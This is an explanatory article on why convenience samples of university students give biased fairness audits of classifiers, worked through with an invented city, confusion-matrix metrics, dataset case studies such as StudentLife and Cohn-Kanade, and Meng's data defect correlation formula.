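# Why student samples cannot stand in for a population in fairness audits of classifiers

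## Samples, populations and fairness audits

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as whether an email is spam or whether a face matches a passport photo. A fairness audit compares a classifier's results between groups of people, such as women and men. An audit needs data from real people, and the easiest people for a research team to reach are often university students. Whether the results hold for people who are not students is a question about sampling, the part of statistics concerned with learning about a population from some of its members.

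Developers seldom write a classifier's rules by hand. They collect examples labelled with the right answers, called training data, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers match those labels as often as possible. They then test the classifier on labelled examples that they held back. A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples that many teams use to compare their classifiers. How people are recruited affects both the training data and the benchmark. If both come from volunteers on one campus, a high score may show little more than that the classifier works on people much like those in its training data.

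### A city and two ways to sample it

The target population is the group of people a claim is about. For a classifier, that is usually everyone it is meant to be used on. Survey statisticians treat such a population as a finite number of well-defined units (*Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*), so a census could in principle determine any figure about it.

Take an invented city with 1,000,000 adults, half of them women. Of these adults, 100,000 are students. The city wants to use a classifier that takes a few seconds of video of a person's face and labels the person drowsy or alert. The label is right for 95% of students and 80% of everyone else. Accuracy for all adults is the average of those two figures, weighted by the size of each group:

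0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 80% = 9.5% + 72% = 81.5%

The classifier is right for 95,000 students and 720,000 other adults. It is wrong for 185,000 people, 180,000 of whom are not students. In a real city, nobody knows the 80% accuracy for non-students in advance, so someone has to estimate it from a sample.

*Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) defines a probability sample as one in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The most basic kind is the simple random sample. If a computer randomly picks 1,000 people from a list of all 1,000,000 adults in a population, each adult has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of selection. If 10% of those adults are students, about 100 of the 1,000 people selected would be students.

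In a probability sample, people's chances of selection need not be equal. Statistics Canada's *Probability sampling* gives the example of a simple random sample of 25,000 Canadian high school students, which would include only a little over 100 from Prince Edward Island, probably too few for a detailed result about the province. The solution is to divide the population into strata (subgroups with their own results) and draw a large enough sample from each. The same problem arises in an audit that reports a figure for women over 60.

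A convenience sample consists of people whom researchers chose because they were easy to reach, and nobody knows what chance any given person had of being included. *On the intercultural sensitivity of university students in multicultural regions*, a study from Macao, reports using a convenience sample of 375 students at the first author's own university. In the invented city, a university laboratory might put up posters and take the first 1,000 students who reply. The 900,000 other adults then have no chance of selection. Each student has some chance, but nobody can calculate it because it depends on who walks past the posters and who needs the money.

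Bailey points out that prominent political polls often get answers from only 1% or 2% of the people they contact. Pew, a well-regarded polling organisation, contacted people at random for one poll, but the share of postgraduate degree holders in its sample was still 12 percentage points too high. Brick, writing separately in the same brief, grants that every real survey departs from the ideal, but he cites studies that found fairly small biases in probability samples even when few people responded. The realistic alternative to a student sample is therefore an imperfect probability sample, which at least starts by giving the other 900,000 adults a chance to be included.

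### Random error and selection bias

Suppose the city draws 1,000 adults at random, all of them take part, and the classifier is right for 83% of them. The true figure is 81.5%, so the estimate is 1.5 points too high. This is random error, which varies from draw to draw and puts some estimates above the true figure and others below it. The usual measure of its size is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of people in the sample. Here it is √(0.815 × 0.185 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points, and roughly 95 draws in 100 give an estimate within two standard errors of the true figure, between 79% and 84%. With 10,000 people, the standard error falls to 0.4 points.

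Now the laboratory tests 1,000 students. Its results cluster around 95%, with a standard error of only 0.7 points, and 95% is 13.5 points too high for the city. That is selection bias: error that arises because the chance of being in the data is related to what the researchers are measuring. Students are likelier than other adults to be in the sample, and the classifier is likelier to be right about them. Both halves are necessary. Had the classifier been right for 81.5% of students and 81.5% of everybody else, a sample made up only of students would have given the city's accuracy correctly, for all its narrowness. (An exact formula ties the size of the error to the correlation between being in the data and the quantity under study.)

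The best-known case is the 1936 straw poll by the magazine *Literary Digest*, which sent out 10 million ballots, got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner of the US presidential election. With that many ballots, the standard error formula gives about three hundredths of a percentage point, so random sampling error cannot explain the miss. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) note in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, that the magazine's earlier polls had picked the winner of every presidential election since 1920. A convenience sample can be right for years, and nothing in the sample itself shows when it will stop being right.

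George Gallup, who correctly predicted the 1936 result, used quota sampling, which is not probability sampling either. His interviewers had to find set numbers of people of various kinds but could choose the individuals. In 1948 he and the two other leading pollsters all used quotas and named the wrong winner. A later review found that the interviewers had tended to pick somewhat better-educated and better-off people within their quotas. Matching a sample to the population on a few traits had not made it match on the others.

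### What a fairness audit computes

In the invented city, the laboratory audits the drowsiness classifier on 2,000 students, 1,000 women and 1,000 men. The laboratory uses an independent test, such as a reaction-time test, to determine who is really drowsy, and finds 200 drowsy people in each group.

| Outcome | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy, labelled drowsy (true positive) | 180 | 160 |
| Drowsy, labelled alert (false negative) | 20 | 40 |
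| Alert, labelled drowsy (false positive) | 30 | 10 |
| Alert, labelled alert (true negative) | 770 | 790 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Four common measures come out of these counts. For each of them the gap is the difference between the two groups.

- Accuracy is the share of all people for whom the label is right. For women it is (180 + 770) / 1,000 = 95%, and for men (160 + 790) / 1,000 = 95%. The gap is zero.
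- The true positive rate is the share of drowsy people whom the classifier labels drowsy: 180 / 200 = 90% for women and 160 / 200 = 80% for men, a gap of 10 percentage points.
- The false positive rate is the share of alert people whom the classifier wrongly labels drowsy: 30 / 800 = 3.75% for women and 10 / 800 = 1.25% for men, a gap of 2.5 points.
- The selection rate is the share of everyone, drowsy or not, who gets the label "drowsy": 210 / 1,000 = 21% for women and 170 / 1,000 = 17% for men, a gap of 4 points.

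The classifier misses twice as many drowsy men as drowsy women, and it raises a false alarm for three times as many alert women as alert men. These errors cancel in the total, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would report that the classifier treats women and men alike. Which gap matters depends on how the label is used. If a missed case ends in a crash, the true positive rate matters more. If workers labelled "drowsy" are sent home without pay, the false positive rate matters more to them.

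The selection rate is practical because an auditor can compute it without knowing who was really drowsy, but it is also the easiest of the four measures to misread. If 200 of the women and 100 of the men had been drowsy, even a classifier that never made a mistake would have shown a 10-point gap in selection rate.

Accuracy has a related weakness. It is a blend of the two error measures:

accuracy = d × TPR + (1 − d) × (1 − FPR)

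where d is the share of people who are drowsy, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Suppose the laboratory repeats the audit in exam week, when half of each group is drowsy, and both error measures stay as they were. Accuracy is then about 93% for women and 89% for men. A gap of nearly 4 points has appeared where there was none, and the classifier has not changed at all.

### Why the people in the data are so often students

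A simple random sample of the city requires a list of all its adults, and researchers must then persuade strangers to cross town and sit in front of a camera. Students are easier to recruit. "The university student as a model organism", a 2010 editorial in Nature Neuroscience, gives the usual reasons. Students are plentiful on campus, they are less likely to have day jobs and so have free time and accept low pay, and many must take part in experiments for course credit. When the data are faces or voices, each person must also consent to the recording and its later use. Most students are adults who can sign for themselves, and they are nearby if the team later needs another signature or session.

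In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) reviewed experiments from many societies and argued that the usual subjects of behavioural research, whom they called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), are unusual among human beings. Their figures on who takes part come from Jeffrey Arnett's *The neglected 95%* (2008). In leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries.

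The figure for students covers only one journal, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, though it may look broader when quoted. In that journal, 67% of the American samples and 80% of the samples from other countries consisted solely of undergraduates in psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues concluded that a randomly chosen American undergraduate was over 4,000 times more likely to be a research participant than a randomly chosen person from outside the West.

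The share has since fallen. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, examined the same journal for 2014 to 2018 and found that university students made up 42% of samples, with 39% in American studies and 54% in studies based mainly elsewhere. Much of the drop seems to come from the use of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which supplied 35% of the samples. Its workers are younger and better educated than the general public, so researchers largely replaced one convenience sample with another.

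In a newer count, *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) coded 1,293 samples published from 2021 to 2023 in five journals of the British Psychological Society. Of these, 245 (18.9%) included only students, and another 98 mixed students with other people. The share of student-only samples ranged from 2.6% in the developmental journal to 34.3% in the general one, the *British Journal of Psychology*. In the society's social psychology journal, the nearest match to the American one, 19.3% of samples included only students and 59% came through crowdsourcing platforms.

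The 19% figure comes from different journals in a different country, so 67%, 42% and 19% do not form a single downward trend. None of these counts covers datasets for classifiers. They do show how strongly researchers are drawn to the nearest participants, and a team on a university campus that needs a thousand faces is drawn to them for the same reason.

### What a result from students is a result about

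Students can be a suitable sample when they are the population of interest. *The merits of undergraduate student samples* (Talarico, 2025) argues that psychology has good reasons to study undergraduates for their own sake, for instance when the research is about how students learn or how they cope with leaving home. Likewise, if a university wanted the drowsiness classifier only for its own lecture halls, students would be the target population and the audit would at least have looked at the right kind of people. Henrich and colleagues similarly argue that narrow samples would do less harm in their own field if researchers confined their conclusions to the populations they had sampled.

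The laboratory's audit found a gap of 10 points in the true positive rate. This figure comes from counting results for the 2,000 students on the day of the test, so it needs no sampling theory to describe them. If the laboratory had drawn the 2,000 at random from a list of the city's 100,000 students, it could have extended the figure to all of them, with a standard error. To extend it to the 1,000,000 adults, the laboratory needs a further fact or assumption about the 900,000 people who had no chance of taking part. Baker and colleagues hold that inference from a non-probability sample can be legitimate, but is only as good as its assumptions, which researchers should state openly.

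Henrich and colleagues suggest two circumstances in which generalising from a narrow sample would be reasonable. Researchers might have good evidence that what they are measuring varies little between populations, or the people in the sample might sit near the middle of the wider range. The invented city meets neither condition for accuracy, since the classifier is right for 95% of students and 80% of everyone else. Those two percentages don't show whether either condition holds for the gap between women and men. The classifier could be much less accurate outside the university and still show the same 10-point gap there, or one three times as large, or one in the opposite direction.

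## How recruiting students changes who is in a dataset

To end up in a student sample, a person usually has to attend the university, take the right course, receive an invitation, volunteer, have a device that runs the study's software, and stay until the end. Each step excludes people who may differ from those who remain in ways that affect the classifier. Many datasets are published with only the final number of participants, so readers cannot tell how many people each step excluded. StudentLife, a public dataset of phone recordings, is an exception because its makers published most of these numbers.

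### From a university to 48 people

*StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) reports on a study of students at Dartmouth College in the United States, who carried Android phones through the ten-week spring term of 2013. An app recorded their movement, their location, the light around them and whether people were talking nearby, and asked them several times a day how they felt. The researchers looked for links between these recordings and depression, stress, loneliness and grades. Other teams have since used the data to train programs that predict stress or mood.

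Dartmouth is an Ivy League college in a small New England town, and its students typically live on campus. Recruiting only from them is enough to exclude nearly everyone: people who never went to university, people a selective college would reject, and most people past their twenties.

All the participants came from Smartphone Programming, a computer science course with 75 students, so the study excluded anyone at Dartmouth who could not program or did not want to. Of the 48 people who finished the study, 10 were women and 38 were men. A random draw of 48 people from a population that was half women would include ten or fewer women only about three times in 100,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the imbalance, which came from the course or from who in the course agreed to take part.

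Anyone in the class was eligible, so the invitation itself probably excluded few people. It would exclude more in the invented city, where the laboratory relies on posters. Sixty of the 75 students joined. Nobody has published why the other 15 did not, but participants had to let a microphone and GPS run in the background and share their phone logs and their grades from the registrar. A review by Choi, Ooi and Lottridge (2024), *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression*, includes an interview study in which 15 students had privacy concerns about microphone data, Bluetooth data and call logs. StudentLife collected all three, so relying on volunteers may well have excluded students who were more concerned about privacy.

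The phone requirement could have excluded more people than any other step inside the classroom, because the app ran on Android and about 60% of the group used iPhones. Wang's team offered every student in the class a Nexus 4. Of the 48 students who finished, 37 carried one and 11 used their own phones. Two grants of $10,000 paid for the Nexus phones, according to *Bioryhthm project monitors students* (2013) in The Dartmouth, the campus newspaper. Without that money, the study would have kept roughly 19 of its 48 people.

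Seven students then left the study and five dropped the course, and the researchers removed their data. Wang and colleagues open their paper by asking why some students burn out, drop classes or leave college, yet their analysis leaves out the five who dropped this class. Of the 48 who stayed, 41 completed all the final questionnaires. The team also emailed students whose phones had stopped uploading and drew prize winners from among those who supplied the most data, so even among the students who finished, the recordings lean towards the more conscientious ones.

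Other studies have lost a much larger share. In the review by Choi and colleagues, one study kept 359 of the 1,180 people who enrolled. In another, 750 people expressed interest and 141 finished. By contrast, a study of students kept 78 of 86.

### The same table for a group of patients

In *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022) combined StudentLife with CrossCheck, a study of people in treatment for schizophrenia and related conditions at a hospital in the New York area. To their knowledge, these were the only two public datasets at the time for predicting changes in mental health symptoms from phone recordings.

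| | StudentLife | CrossCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Source of participants | One computer science course | Treatment programmes at one psychiatric hospital |
| Participants | 48 | 61 |
| Intended length | 10 weeks | 1 year |
| Women | 10 (21%) | 25 (41%) |
| Mean age (standard deviation) | Not available | 37.1 years (13.9) |
| White | 23 (48%) | 22 (36%) |
| Asian | 23 (48%) | 1 (2%) |
| African American | 2 (4%) | 18 (30%) |
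| Other, multiracial or not recorded | 0 | 20 (33%) |
| Phone | Own Android phone or a lent Nexus 4 | Lent Samsung Galaxy S5 |

CrossCheck is also a convenience sample, but with different entry conditions. Its participants needed a diagnosis, a psychiatric crisis within the past year, a sixth-grade reading level and the ability to operate a smartphone. It included a wider range of ages than a university course normally would, and far more Black participants. The two datasets combined, with 109 people, are still nothing like a cross-section of the public, because a healthy 50-year-old bus driver, for example, could not have joined either study.

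The cell for StudentLife's ages is empty, although the researchers may well have them, since the students gave demographic information in an entry survey. StudentLife's *Dataset Details*, the page that describes the public files, lists the entry and exit surveys as still "to be added once anonymized", and the researchers removed data that might identify someone. This precaution is sensible because classmates could easily recognise the only 45-year-old in a group of 48, but it prevents outsiders from comparing results by age or confirming that the group was young. The closest clue to the students' ages is that 30 were undergraduates and 18 were graduate students.

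### Absent, thin and untypical strata

Recruitment can damage a stratum in three ways, only two of which are visible in a composition table. Suppose 2% of the students in the invented city are over 40, and the laboratory's 2,000 volunteers match this share. The audit then includes 40 people over 40, 20 of them women.

A student sample may include nobody over 75, in which case the audit has no result for that age group. JAFFE, a set of photographs that researchers still use to test programs that read facial expressions, has a similar gap. Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba explain in *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Database* that it consists of 213 images of ten Japanese women, taken in a university psychology department, so an audit using only these images cannot produce a figure for men.

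If a fifth of the 20 women over 40 are drowsy, as in the laboratory's full sample, the true positive rate for that group is calculated from four people and can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. StudentLife has the same problem with women of any age, because it has only ten, and each one shifts the group's accuracy by ten percentage points. It has even fewer people with severe depression. Two of the 40 students with a depression score at the start of term fell into the two most severe categories, as did four of 38 at the end. An auditor who wanted the true positive rate for severely depressed women would have at most four people to calculate it from at either point.

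The third defect is that the 40 people over 40 are all mature students, who have gone back to university, can get to campus during the day and are well enough to study. Say the city has 450,000 adults over 40, of whom 2,000 are students. If the classifier is right for 95% of students at every age and for 80% of everyone else, the audit will put its accuracy for people over 40 at around 95%. The true figure is (2,000 × 95% + 448,000 × 80%) / 450,000, or about 80.1%. The audit's estimate is therefore nearly 15 points too high, even though including a row for the over-40s makes the composition table look better.

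Measures that count people share this blind spot. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, borrowed several from ecology, where biologists use them to describe how varied the species at a site are. Two correspond closely to the first two defects. Richness, R, is the number of groups with at least one member, so it falls when a stratum is absent. The Shannon evenness index shows how equally the members are spread over the groups that are present:

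evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln R

where p is each group's share of the sample. It runs from near 0, when one group has almost everybody, to 1, when all groups are the same size. For women and men in StudentLife, R is 2 and the evenness is 0.51 / 0.69, or about 0.74. For JAFFE, R is 1, ln R is zero and the evenness has no value. A single mature student is enough to raise richness by one, however little that person resembles other people of the same age.

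### What narrows along with age

Recruiting students narrows the range of several characteristics besides age, even compared with other young people, so a 22-year-old at university is not typical of 22-year-olds in general. People who discuss student samples tend to focus on age, partly because it is easy to record.

Education is the plainest case. Everyone in StudentLife had got into a selective college, whereas CrossCheck asked only for a sixth-grade reading level.

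Long-term illness and daily medication become more common with age, so a student sample will include few people whose medication makes them sleepy. A dataset for a drowsiness classifier should include some of them. But students are not healthier in every respect. Adler and colleagues cite research in which university students, like patients with schizophrenia, had more symptoms of depression and anxiety than the general population.

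Income affects the data more indirectly. Few full-time students live on a full-time wage or a pension, and income affects how old someone's phone is and whether they have a quiet bedroom to themselves. StudentLife estimated sleep partly from light and sound, so sharing a room could affect those estimates.

Students' daily routine shaped StudentLife. Classes ran between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and most of the students went to bed between midnight and 4 a.m. Wang and colleagues designed some of their measures around this routine. They inferred indoor movement from the college's Wi-Fi network and used each student's location to exclude conversation detected during lectures. Anyone running the same system on night-shift nurses would have to replace those parts.

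Recruiting students can also narrow the range of phone use in a dataset. The sleep estimate relied partly on when the phone was locked and when it lay still, which works best for people who keep their phone close by all evening, and these participants had signed up for a course on programming smartphones.

The same behaviour can mean different things in different groups. In the studies that Choi and colleagues reviewed, students and other adults with stress, anxiety or depression tended to visit fewer places and sit still for longer. Employees who moved less at work tended to perform better. Some of the student studies also used time spent on campus as a signal, which has no equivalent for a retired person.

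This makes one early statement about StudentLife look hasty. NNED's *StudentLife* (2014) relayed an announcement suggesting that the app "may be used in the general population", for instance to improve employees' productivity. The evidence for this came from 48 students on one course. The later findings on employees suggest that at least one of the app's signals could have the opposite meaning in a workplace.

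### How often phone studies rely on students

StudentLife's makers disclosed an unusual amount about it, but their choice to recruit students was ordinary. Choi and colleagues found 40 studies, published up to 2023, that used smartphone sensors to detect stress, anxiety or mild depression, and 28 of them recruited students. The others recruited employees of a particular organisation or adults with no common affiliation.

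The reviewers left out studies of people with severe mental disorders, so CrossCheck could not have qualified, and the share of students in all phone research on mental health is probably lower than 28 in 40. But the 28 studies cover fewer than 28 separate groups of people, because two of them reanalysed StudentLife's data and so count the same 48 students twice. Two studies from 2023 checked whether their methods worked more widely by testing them on students from other years, classes and institutions.

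Phone requirements further limited who could take part. Eleven of the 40 studies accepted only Android phones and two accepted only iPhones. Not all of these studies had phones to lend.

### Faces recorded in laboratories

Datasets of facial expressions show a similar narrowing in age, although the evidence that recruiting students caused it is less direct. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues examined 20 datasets for training and testing programs that label faces as happy, angry, afraid and so on. Eleven came from laboratory recordings, seven from internet searches and two from films and television. The laboratory datasets had the narrowest range of ages and races.

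They also contain fewer people than their size suggests. The 11 laboratory sets have between 10 and 123 participants each, and one of them, MUG, has 70,654 images of 52 people.

Most of the datasets came without full demographic records, so the researchers estimated participants' apparent age, sex and race from photographs using FairFace, a model that is less accurate for age than for the other two. *DSAP* (2023), by the same three researchers, clustered the 20 datasets by estimated age. In nine of the 11 laboratory sets, at least two-thirds of the participants had an estimated age between 20 and 29, and in some sets all of them did. The two exceptions were a dataset of children and a set of ten people in their twenties and thirties. Recruiting on a campus would produce this pattern, but so would recruiting young office workers, so the estimated ages don't show whether the participants were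 students.

A dataset's description can hide a lot about who is in it. *Comprehensive Database for Facial Expression Analysis* (Kanade, Cohn and Tian, 2000) describes the Cohn-Kanade database as "a large, representative test-bed", but also reports that the 210 adults filmed were aged 18 to 50, and that 69% were women and 81% were Euro-American. *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2010) calls the database one of the most widely used for developing and evaluating programs that analyse facial expressions.

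The version released to other researchers had a narrower age range. The Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's page for the *Cohn-Kanade AU-Coded Facial Expression Database* lists 100 participants aged 18 to 30, so everyone over 30 who was filmed was left out of the release. This happened after recruitment, at a step few people would think to check. The age range fits a university sample well, but it does not prove that the participants were students.

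Lucey and colleagues later enlarged the set to 123 people. Their paper repeats the age range of 18 to 50 for all 210 adults filmed, which doesn't show how old the 123 were. They also added spontaneous smiles that participants had given the experimenter between tasks. Only 66 people had a usable smile, and 91% of them were women, so only about six were men, although men made up 31% of the original group.

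### Why images from the web are convenience samples too

Collecting faces from the internet avoids relying on students and produces far larger datasets, such as AffectNet, which has 291,652 images. But a face gets into such a dataset only if somebody photographed it and posted the picture near words that matched the researchers' search, and the search engine then returned it. People who rarely appear in online photographs may have no chance of being included. Because nobody can calculate any given person's chance of inclusion, even a dataset with hundreds of thousands of these images is still a convenience sample.

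Most of the people in these images are also anonymous, so the developers do not know their ages or how many different people the images show. By FairFace's estimates, the web sets cover a wider range of ages and races than the laboratory sets, but people in their twenties are still the largest group.

Face datasets collected outside the laboratory introduce a different problem, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call stereotypical bias. This is an association between a group of people and a label. For instance, women are overrepresented in pictures of happy faces and underrepresented in pictures of angry ones. Most laboratory datasets avoid this because every participant acts out every expression.

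The same researchers tested how each kind of imbalance affects a classifier. They drew training sets of about 117,000 images from AffectNet, varied the share of women and measured the true positive rate for each expression. Removing women from the training data altogether did little harm. The largest effect was on anger in women, where the rate differed by about 20% between training on men only and training on women only. Removing women only from the happy images did much more harm. The classifier then recognised fewer than 40% of happy women, compared with over 85% when women made up more than a tenth of the happy faces.

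Leaving a group out of the training data therefore need not ruin a classifier, at least when the group is one sex and the task is reading expressions. The researchers warn against assuming the same for age. If a group is missing from the test data, an auditor has no result for those people, however the classifier was trained.

### Voices with no age attached

Auditors of speech datasets often cannot tell which groups are missing. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 datasets used to build detectors of synthetic voices. Only 19 give the number of speakers along with labels for women and men. Information on age, accent, ethnicity and disability is largely missing. An auditor therefore cannot reliably use the published labels to compute a gap between women and men for about half of these datasets, or between age groups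 for nearly all of them.

A dataset with many recordings may still represent few speakers. One has 183,400 utterances based on a single woman's voice, and another has 122,985 based on two women's voices. Most of the datasets (25 of 39) cover only one language, usually English or Chinese.

Testing a detector on a second dataset may not bring in new people. Staněk and colleagues traced many of the 39 datasets back to the same few collections of real speech. Four of the 39 list the same number of speakers, 46 men and 61 women, which suggests that they share a group of speakers. A developer could train a detector on one of these datasets, test it on another and mistake a good score for evidence that it works on speakers it wasn't trained on.

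Poor records are a wider problem in fairness research. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed more than 200 datasets and described a "documentation debt" across the field. One example is German Credit, a popular dataset of loan applicants. Many researchers have used its sex label to compare women and men, although existing documentation shows that the applicants' sex cannot be reliably recovered from the data.

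Some newer datasets do better. Half of the 50 speakers in *SCDF* (2025) are women, and the dataset includes annotations for ethnicity and education level. But its genuine speech comes from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings, so its speakers are largely politicians, who have had far more practice speaking into a microphone than most people their age.

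## Why recruiting more students does not remove the error

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it does not remove the error that comes from sampling only students. In the invented city, a laboratory that tests 10,000 students instead of 1,000 will have a smaller standard error, but its estimate for all adults will still be about 13.5 points too high. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Xiao-Li Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for this error, which shows why extra students don't help.

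### Deriving the formula

Each adult in the city has a score, G, which is 1 if the classifier labels that person correctly and 0 otherwise. The average of G over all 1,000,000 adults is the classifier's true accuracy in the city, 0.815. Each adult also has a second number, R, which is 1 if the person is in the dataset and 0 otherwise. The average of R is f, the share of the population in the dataset. If the laboratory tests 10,000 students, f is 0.01.

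Now multiply the two numbers. R × G is 1 only for people who are in the dataset and whom the classifier labels correctly. There are 9,500 of them, so the average of R × G over the whole city is 0.0095. Dividing by f gives 0.95, the accuracy that the laboratory measures. The error is this figure minus the true one:

error = average(R × G) / f − average(G) = [average(R × G) − f × average(G)] / f

The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which is positive when they tend to be high for the same people. Here it is 0.0095 − 0.01 × 0.815 = 0.00135, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.135, or 13.5 points.

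The last step replaces the covariance with something easier to interpret. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the standard deviations of the two numbers. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this and dividing by f leaves

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of G in the population. This is algebra, with no assumption about how people came to be in the data, so it holds equally for a random draw, a poster campaign and a web search. It does require that the people in the data belong to the target population and that their recorded scores are correct.

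### What each factor measures

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the dataset and the quantity the researchers are averaging. A positive value means that people the classifier labels correctly are more likely than others to be in the data.

The square root measures how scarce the data are. It depends on f, the share of the population in the dataset, falling to zero when the dataset covers everyone and growing without limit as f approaches zero. A dataset of 10,000 people therefore gives a smaller square root in a town of 20,000 than in a city of 1,000,000.

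The standard deviation, σ, measures how much scores vary from person to person. If the classifier were right for everybody, σ would be zero and a single volunteer would be enough to measure its accuracy. For scores of 0 and 1, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true accuracy. In the city, σ is therefore √(0.815 × 0.185), or 0.388.

Random selection keeps the correlation small. When a computer picks names at random from a list, a person's chance of being selected does not depend on whether the classifier is right about them, so the correlation is zero on average and any single draw has only a small one by chance. Meng shows that for a simple random sample the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), where N is the size of the population. In the city, the typical correlation is therefore about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. For a random sample of 10,000 people, the formula gives 0.001 × 9.95 × 0.388, or about 0.004,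 which is the usual standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

A sample of 10,000 is a smaller fraction of a larger population, but under random selection the correlation shrinks enough to cancel this effect, so pollsters can use samples of similar size for a city and a country. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well. Recruiting with campus posters is not random selection, and nothing about it makes the correlation smaller in a bigger city. If the correlation stays the same, the error grows with √N when measured in the standard errors of a random sample. Meng calls this the law of large populations.

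### From 10,000 students to all 100,000

The city's figures are all known, so the formula can be turned round to find the correlation:

ρ = 0.135 / (9.95 × 0.388) = 0.035

A correlation of 0.035 is large here, though it would hardly be worth reporting in most research. R and G are both 0 or 1, and only 1% of the city is in the data, so the correlation could not have been anywhere near 1. If the classifier had been right for all 10,000 students, the error would have been 18.5 points and the correlation would have reached its maximum of 0.048. The actual value is nearly three-quarters of that. It is also 35 times the typical value under random selection, so the estimate is 35 standard errors from the truth.

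Another way to express the damage is the effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data in hand. A simple random sample of m people has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of the actual error gives

m = σ² / error² = 0.1508 / 0.0182 = 8.3

Meng's version, f / ((1 − f)ρ²), gives the same answer. A sample of 10,000 students estimates the classifier's accuracy in the city about as well as eight adults picked at random. This comparison slightly overstates how useful the student sample is, because eight random adults could err in either direction and another eight would improve the estimate.

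Suppose the laboratory now tests every student in the city. The table assumes that the smaller samples also happen to show exactly 95%.

| Students tested | √((1 − f)/f) | Correlation | Error | Effective sample size | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.011 | 13.5 points | 8 | 93.6% to 96.4% |
| 10,000 | 9.95 | 0.035 | 13.5 points | 8 | 94.6% to 95.4% |
| 100,000 | 3.00 | 0.116 | 13.5 points | 8 | 94.9% to 95.1% |

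Testing more students makes the data less scarce, as the laboratory hoped, but it also raises the correlation by exactly enough to cancel the gain. The correlation rises because the dataset includes a larger share of all students, so being in the dataset becomes more nearly the same as being a student. The correlation therefore depends on the sample size as well as the recruitment method, and a low value in a small sample does not show that the method is sound.

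The error begins to fall only once the laboratory has tested all 100,000 students and has to recruit from outside the university. Even then, it falls slowly if the laboratory only increases the sample size. The laboratory would need to add 500,000 other adults, bringing the total tested to 60% of the city, to lower the measured accuracy to 82.5%, one percentage point above the true figure.

A large dataset can give a better estimate than a small random survey if it covers most of the population. Meng compares a survey of 1% of a population, with a 60% response rate, to administrative records that cover 80% of it. The records would give the better estimate even if the correlation between being included and the value being measured were up to 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. A tax office may have records on that scale, but a university laboratory that collects its own images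 does not.

### A narrow interval around the wrong figure

The last column of the table is the most misleading result from a large student sample. The usual 95% interval runs two standard errors either side of the estimate, and an auditor calculates the standard error from only the sample's accuracy and size. People outside the sample don't affect the result, so as n grows, the interval narrows around the classifier's accuracy for students, which is 95%.

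The true figure of 81.5% is about 20 of these standard errors away with 1,000 students, 62 with 10,000 and 196 with 100,000. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A small biased sample at least has a wide interval, which shows readers that the estimate is uncertain. That helps little here, because the interval would reach down to 81.5% only with about ten students or fewer, too few for the standard error formula to be much use.

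Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the effect with ratings of AI systems. They used PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people rated every response they received from a chatbot, so the true average was known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest. With 5% of the responses in the sample, the correlation was 0.029 in size, a little below the city's 0.035. The bias persisted as the researchers added ratings, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The experiment shows that a correlation this small can cause lasting bias, but not how common such bias is, because Kawano and colleagues built it in deliberately.

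### The polls before the 2016 US election

Elections are useful for studying selection bias because the true result is soon known. Meng used the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey of American adults. He took the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters and compared their answers with the result in each state. The correlation between supporting Donald Trump and being in the data averaged about −0.005, which means that his voters were slightly less likely than other voters to be included.

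Meng then asked what a correlation of that size would do to all the polls of the campaign put together. By what he calls a very rough "guesstimate", they amounted to responses from up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With f at 0.01 and support near 50%, the formula gives

error = −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 = −0.025

The pooled polls would put Trump's support 2.5 points too low. Their sample of 2.3 million would have an effective size of about 400, a loss of more than 99.9%. A random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 5 points, but someone who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of less than 0.07 points.

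A tiny difference in response rates, such as 0.95% among Trump's voters and 1.05% among other voters, is enough to produce a correlation of −0.005 between voting for Trump and responding to polls.

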